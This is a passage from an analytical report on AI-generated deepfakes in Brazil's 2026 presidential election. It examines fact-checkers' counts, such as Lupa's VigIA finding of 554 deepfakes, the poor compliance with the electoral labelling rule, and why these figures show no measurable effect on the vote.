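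Lupa also produced a wider study of 1,294 professional fact-checks in at least ten languages, which *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in April. The study suggests that the problem is not limited to Brazil. But it has the same limitation as the national figure, because fact-checkers choose what to check and tend to pick claims that are already spreading and that they can test.

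During the campaign, Lupa's VigIA project analysed 920 items that used AI and classified 554 of them, or 60%, as deepfakes, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026). Most of the posts lacked the label that the electoral rules require. The article appeared on 2 October, two days before the first round, so the count leaves out the run-off campaign.

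The labelling result is more useful than the other for judging the rules, because it shows poor compliance with the TSE's easiest rule. It may reflect the behaviour of supporters and anonymous accounts more than that of official campaigns, which have lawyers and more to lose.

The 60% figure describes only the AI content that VigIA analysed, not the campaign as a whole, because every item in the sample used AI. Ordinary posts with false captions would not change the percentage, however many circulated in the same weeks. VigIA and the DFRLab also searched different elections by different methods, so comparing the 554 deepfakes with the 75 uses of AI that the DFRLab found in 2024 does not show that the problem had grown sevenfold. Deepfakes had very probably become more common, given Lupa's earlier figure, but nobody can calculate by how much from these numbers.

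None of the counts measures an effect on votes. Each post counts once, however many people saw it. Even a view shows only that a video played. The viewer may have recognised it as fake, or believed it and still voted as she already planned to. A false endorsement of Flávio Bolsonaro gains him no votes if it circulates only among people who already support him.

### The vote

Brazilians voted in the first round on 4 October 2026. By 23 October, El Día described the race as a contest between Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro. The constitution sets the run-off for the last Sunday of October, which was the 25th. A search found no official results for either round.

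It also found no evidence linking AI content to the outcome. To establish a link, researchers would need to know who saw the material and how similar voters who had not seen it behaved. They might, for example, survey the same people before and after a deepfake spread. That is difficult when much of the sharing happens in private groups, and harder in a presidential race, where voters hear about the candidates from many other sources.

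César (2026), in *IA amplia escala das campanhas, mas não é atalho para vencer eleição*, had earlier reported a specialist's view that AI makes campaigns cheaper, but that producing more content guarantees nothing without more reach and engagement. Some of the fake endorsements clearly did reach a large audience, which complicates this a little. But the basic point holds, because a campaign that makes a thousand videos is still competing for the same voters' attention as its rivals, who can make a thousand too.

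Votes may be too narrow a measure in any case. *O que é política sintética?* (DiP, Terto and colleagues, 2026) is a December interview with the anthropologist Isabela Kalil about "synthetic politics", a term for the way AI is changing how people produce and circulate political content. Those changes can happen without affecting who wins an election. The women in Toledo's investigation, for example, used political loyalty to find customers, and would have done so whichever candidate was ahead.

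Doria's April forecast of a hellish election is hard to test against any of this. He did not say what would count as hellish, and his reasons were the PT's treatment of liberals, the right's promise of an amnesty and the lack of a liberal candidate. A voter who had to sort real endorsements from fake ones in October might agree with his title, but the fakes would not show that his reasons were right. He made no known predictions about deepfakes, labels or chatbots.
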